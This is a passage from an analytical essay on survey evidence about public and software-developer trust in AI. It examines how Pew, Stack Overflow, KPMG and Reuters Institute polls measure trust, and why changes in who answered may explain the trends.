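The public also associates "AI" with different things. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. The word's meaning has also changed over time. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that people had become less trusting than in a 17-country study from 2022. ChatGPT didn't exist when people answered the earlier survey, so at least part of the decline may come from people rating a different technology.

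### People who judge from a distance

Half of US adults don't use chatbots, and about seven in ten of them told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. Most non-users gave possible inaccuracy as one reason for not using them. They may be right about the errors for the tasks they have in mind, but if a new release fixed those errors, they wouldn't find out from their own use.

Some people know AI mainly from search. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, while 49% used chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries but did not use chatbots. They learn about AI from one free product, which may be a poor guide to paid models.

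The trust questions above can't show how many people judge today's systems by a version they tried in 2023, because they don't cover which version respondents have used or when. The results give equal weight to someone who gave up on GPT-3.5 and someone who works with the newest model all day.

A better survey would name a kind of task, such as answering questions about drug interactions, and ask people how many answers out of 100 the AI system they usually use would get right. Testers would put the same kind of questions to those systems, and the pollster would repeat both steps after a new release. If people's estimates typically differ from the average by 25 points, two polls of 1,000 people each would be enough to measure the change in the average to within about two points. Comparing the estimates with the test results would also show who overestimated their system and who underestimated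 it, which a yes-or-no question about trust can't show.

The closest evidence comes from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people overestimated how often language models were right. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Quinnipiac result, because people in the experiments judged a fluent answer and its explanation, while people answering the telephone poll had only a general idea of AI to go on. The same person could easily distrust AI in general and believe most of what it tells her.

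Polls would also have to be more frequent, since several AI releases come between one annual poll and the next. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on questions about AI use that Americans answered in April, August and November 2025. Questions about AI's accuracy, asked at similar intervals, would at least show whether opinion changes within months or takes years.

### Did developers really lose trust?

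Programmers should be among the first to notice when AI gives better answers, since they can run the code it writes. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has surveyed them about AI every year since 2023. The best-known finding is that their trust in AI fell sharply from 2023 to 2025.

Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of the output from AI tools in their work. That year 43% trusted it highly or somewhat, one percentage point more than in 2023, according to Stack Overflow's owner, Prosus (2024). In 2025 the figure fell to 33% (Waters, 2026). Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that distrust had grown from 31% to 46%. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% to 79%.

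Much of the fall in trust may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, about 37,300 people answered the trust question, almost exactly the number who said they already used AI tools. About 45,900 answered the question about whether they viewed the tools favourably, which matches the number who used them or planned to soon. People who had no interest in AI seem to have skipped both questions.

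Suppose Stack Overflow asked everyone both questions in 2025. That year, 79% of developers used AI tools and 84% used them or planned to. The middle column below shows what the results would have been if these people had the same opinions as in 2024 and everyone else had answered negatively.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 if users' opinions had not changed | 2025 as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 43% | 34% | 33% |
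| Distrust it | 30% | 45% | 46% |
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| View them unfavourably | 6% | 21% | 20% |

The match is so close that the fall could have happened without any user changing her mind, though it doesn't prove this. Some non-users must have been neutral, in which case users did become somewhat more negative. Still, the size of the fall is not reliable evidence of what developers learned from using AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) offers another explanation for the change among students, a neutral option that it says was new in 2025. But the 2024 question already had one, and 27% of all respondents chose it.

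Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 45% of developers named solutions that were "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, the most common one, and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. Developers can have these complaints even while models improve. An error that appears only in a rare case may take a programmer an afternoon to fix, compared with a minute for one that makes the code fail at once. As the obvious errors disappear, a larger share of the remaining ones will be these rare-case errors, so programmers may reasonably trust unchecked code less even though more of it is correct.

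### A new question in 2026

For 2026, Stack Overflow rewrote the question, so the trend stops there. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) describes a "huge increase" in developers with some trust in AI's output, from 31% to more than 87%. The new figure includes everyone who picked any of these four answers:

| How developers trusted AI output in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
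| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

Another 12% did not trust it for most work tasks. A developer who trusts AI only when she can easily check it might well have answered "somewhat distrust" a year earlier, so the two figures can't be compared. Favourable views of AI tools, which rose from 60% to 62%, are a better measure of the change. Meanwhile, the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled, although the test was faulty.

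The new answers are more informative than the old ones because they describe when developers trust AI. Nearly half say they trust it where checking is easy, which is close to the procedural norm that should still hold when the model changes. The tasks they use AI for fit this pattern. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. These limits are sensible because developers can recognise mistakes in familiar code, whereas mistakes in live systems can affect customers.

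It is less certain whether developers keep to them. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as AI wrote more of the code. In the 2026 survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, while 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI answer.

The survey may also be losing the developers who are happiest with AI. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. Many developers now visit the site less because a chatbot answers their simple questions. Responses fell from over 65,000 in 2024 to about 31,000 in 2026. If the missing developers are disproportionately those whom AI serves well, the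 survey will understate developers' trust by more each year.

### Users, students and countries

People who use AI more say they trust it more. In 2026, 71% of developers who used AI daily viewed it favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. In a smaller poll that year, 47% of weekly users said lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users (Stack Overflow, *Domain expertise still wanted*, 2026). The gap is much wider in health care. Angus Reid Forum USA (2026) reports that 88% of those who used AI for health trusted it, compared with 38% of those who didn't.

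Experience with AI may build trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. The trend over time favours the second explanation for the gap between users and non-users. If using AI for health raised a person's chance of trusting it from 38% to 88%, every 10-point increase in use would add five points to overall trust. With a similar gap for information in general, the 14-point rise in people researching topics with AI should have raised Quinnipiac's trust figure by about seven points, but the figure fell by one. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that most of the gap existed before people started using AI.

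Differences by age also suggest that daily use of a helpful tool doesn't make people like the industry behind it. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet in the Pew survey those under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

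In 2024, 49% of people learning to code trusted the accuracy of AI output, compared with 42% of professional developers. Both groups could have been right about the answers they received, since learners tend to ask about standard problems that appear often in training data. But learners are also less able to spot a bad answer, so part of the difference may come from errors they missed.

It is harder to argue that differences in trust between countries reflect differences in reliability. In the 2025 survey, 56% of developers in India trusted AI output, compared with 41% in Ukraine, 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. Developers everywhere can use many of the same models, and 81% of all respondents used OpenAI's. Indian and German programmers may do different work, interpret "somewhat trust" differently or include different shares of non-users. But their work would have to differ enormously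 for a model to deserve more than twice as much trust in India as in Germany. The public shows a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI, and North America and Europe as more sceptical.

### Low trust and heavy use

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of people used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it. So at least a fifth of people regularly used AI without being willing to trust it. Use has kept growing since those interviews began. Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

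Using a system one distrusts can be sensible. A person may ask a chatbot for ten ideas and discard nine, or have it draft a letter and then correct it. It becomes dangerous when people accept answers despite doubting the system, which seems to be common with news. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, on a 2026 Reuters Institute report, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide. Of these users, 44% trust AI-generated news and 4% regularly click through to the original sources. If both figures describe the same users, at least 52% neither trust AI-generated news nor regularly open its sources. Some of them may check elsewhere, but it is unlikely that half of all users do. Surveys of stated trust would count these people as sceptics, although many of them accept errors as easily as people who trust AI-generated news.

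The evidence therefore points to both undertrust and overreliance, mostly in different people. Undertrust is clearest among the half of American adults who don't use chatbots. Many of them cite errors, but without using chatbots they are unlikely to see those errors corrected. Overreliance is clearest among regular users, on questions such as news where a wrong answer has no consequences for them. Developers come closest to matching their trust to the task, at least in polls, and mistakes are easiest to find in their field.
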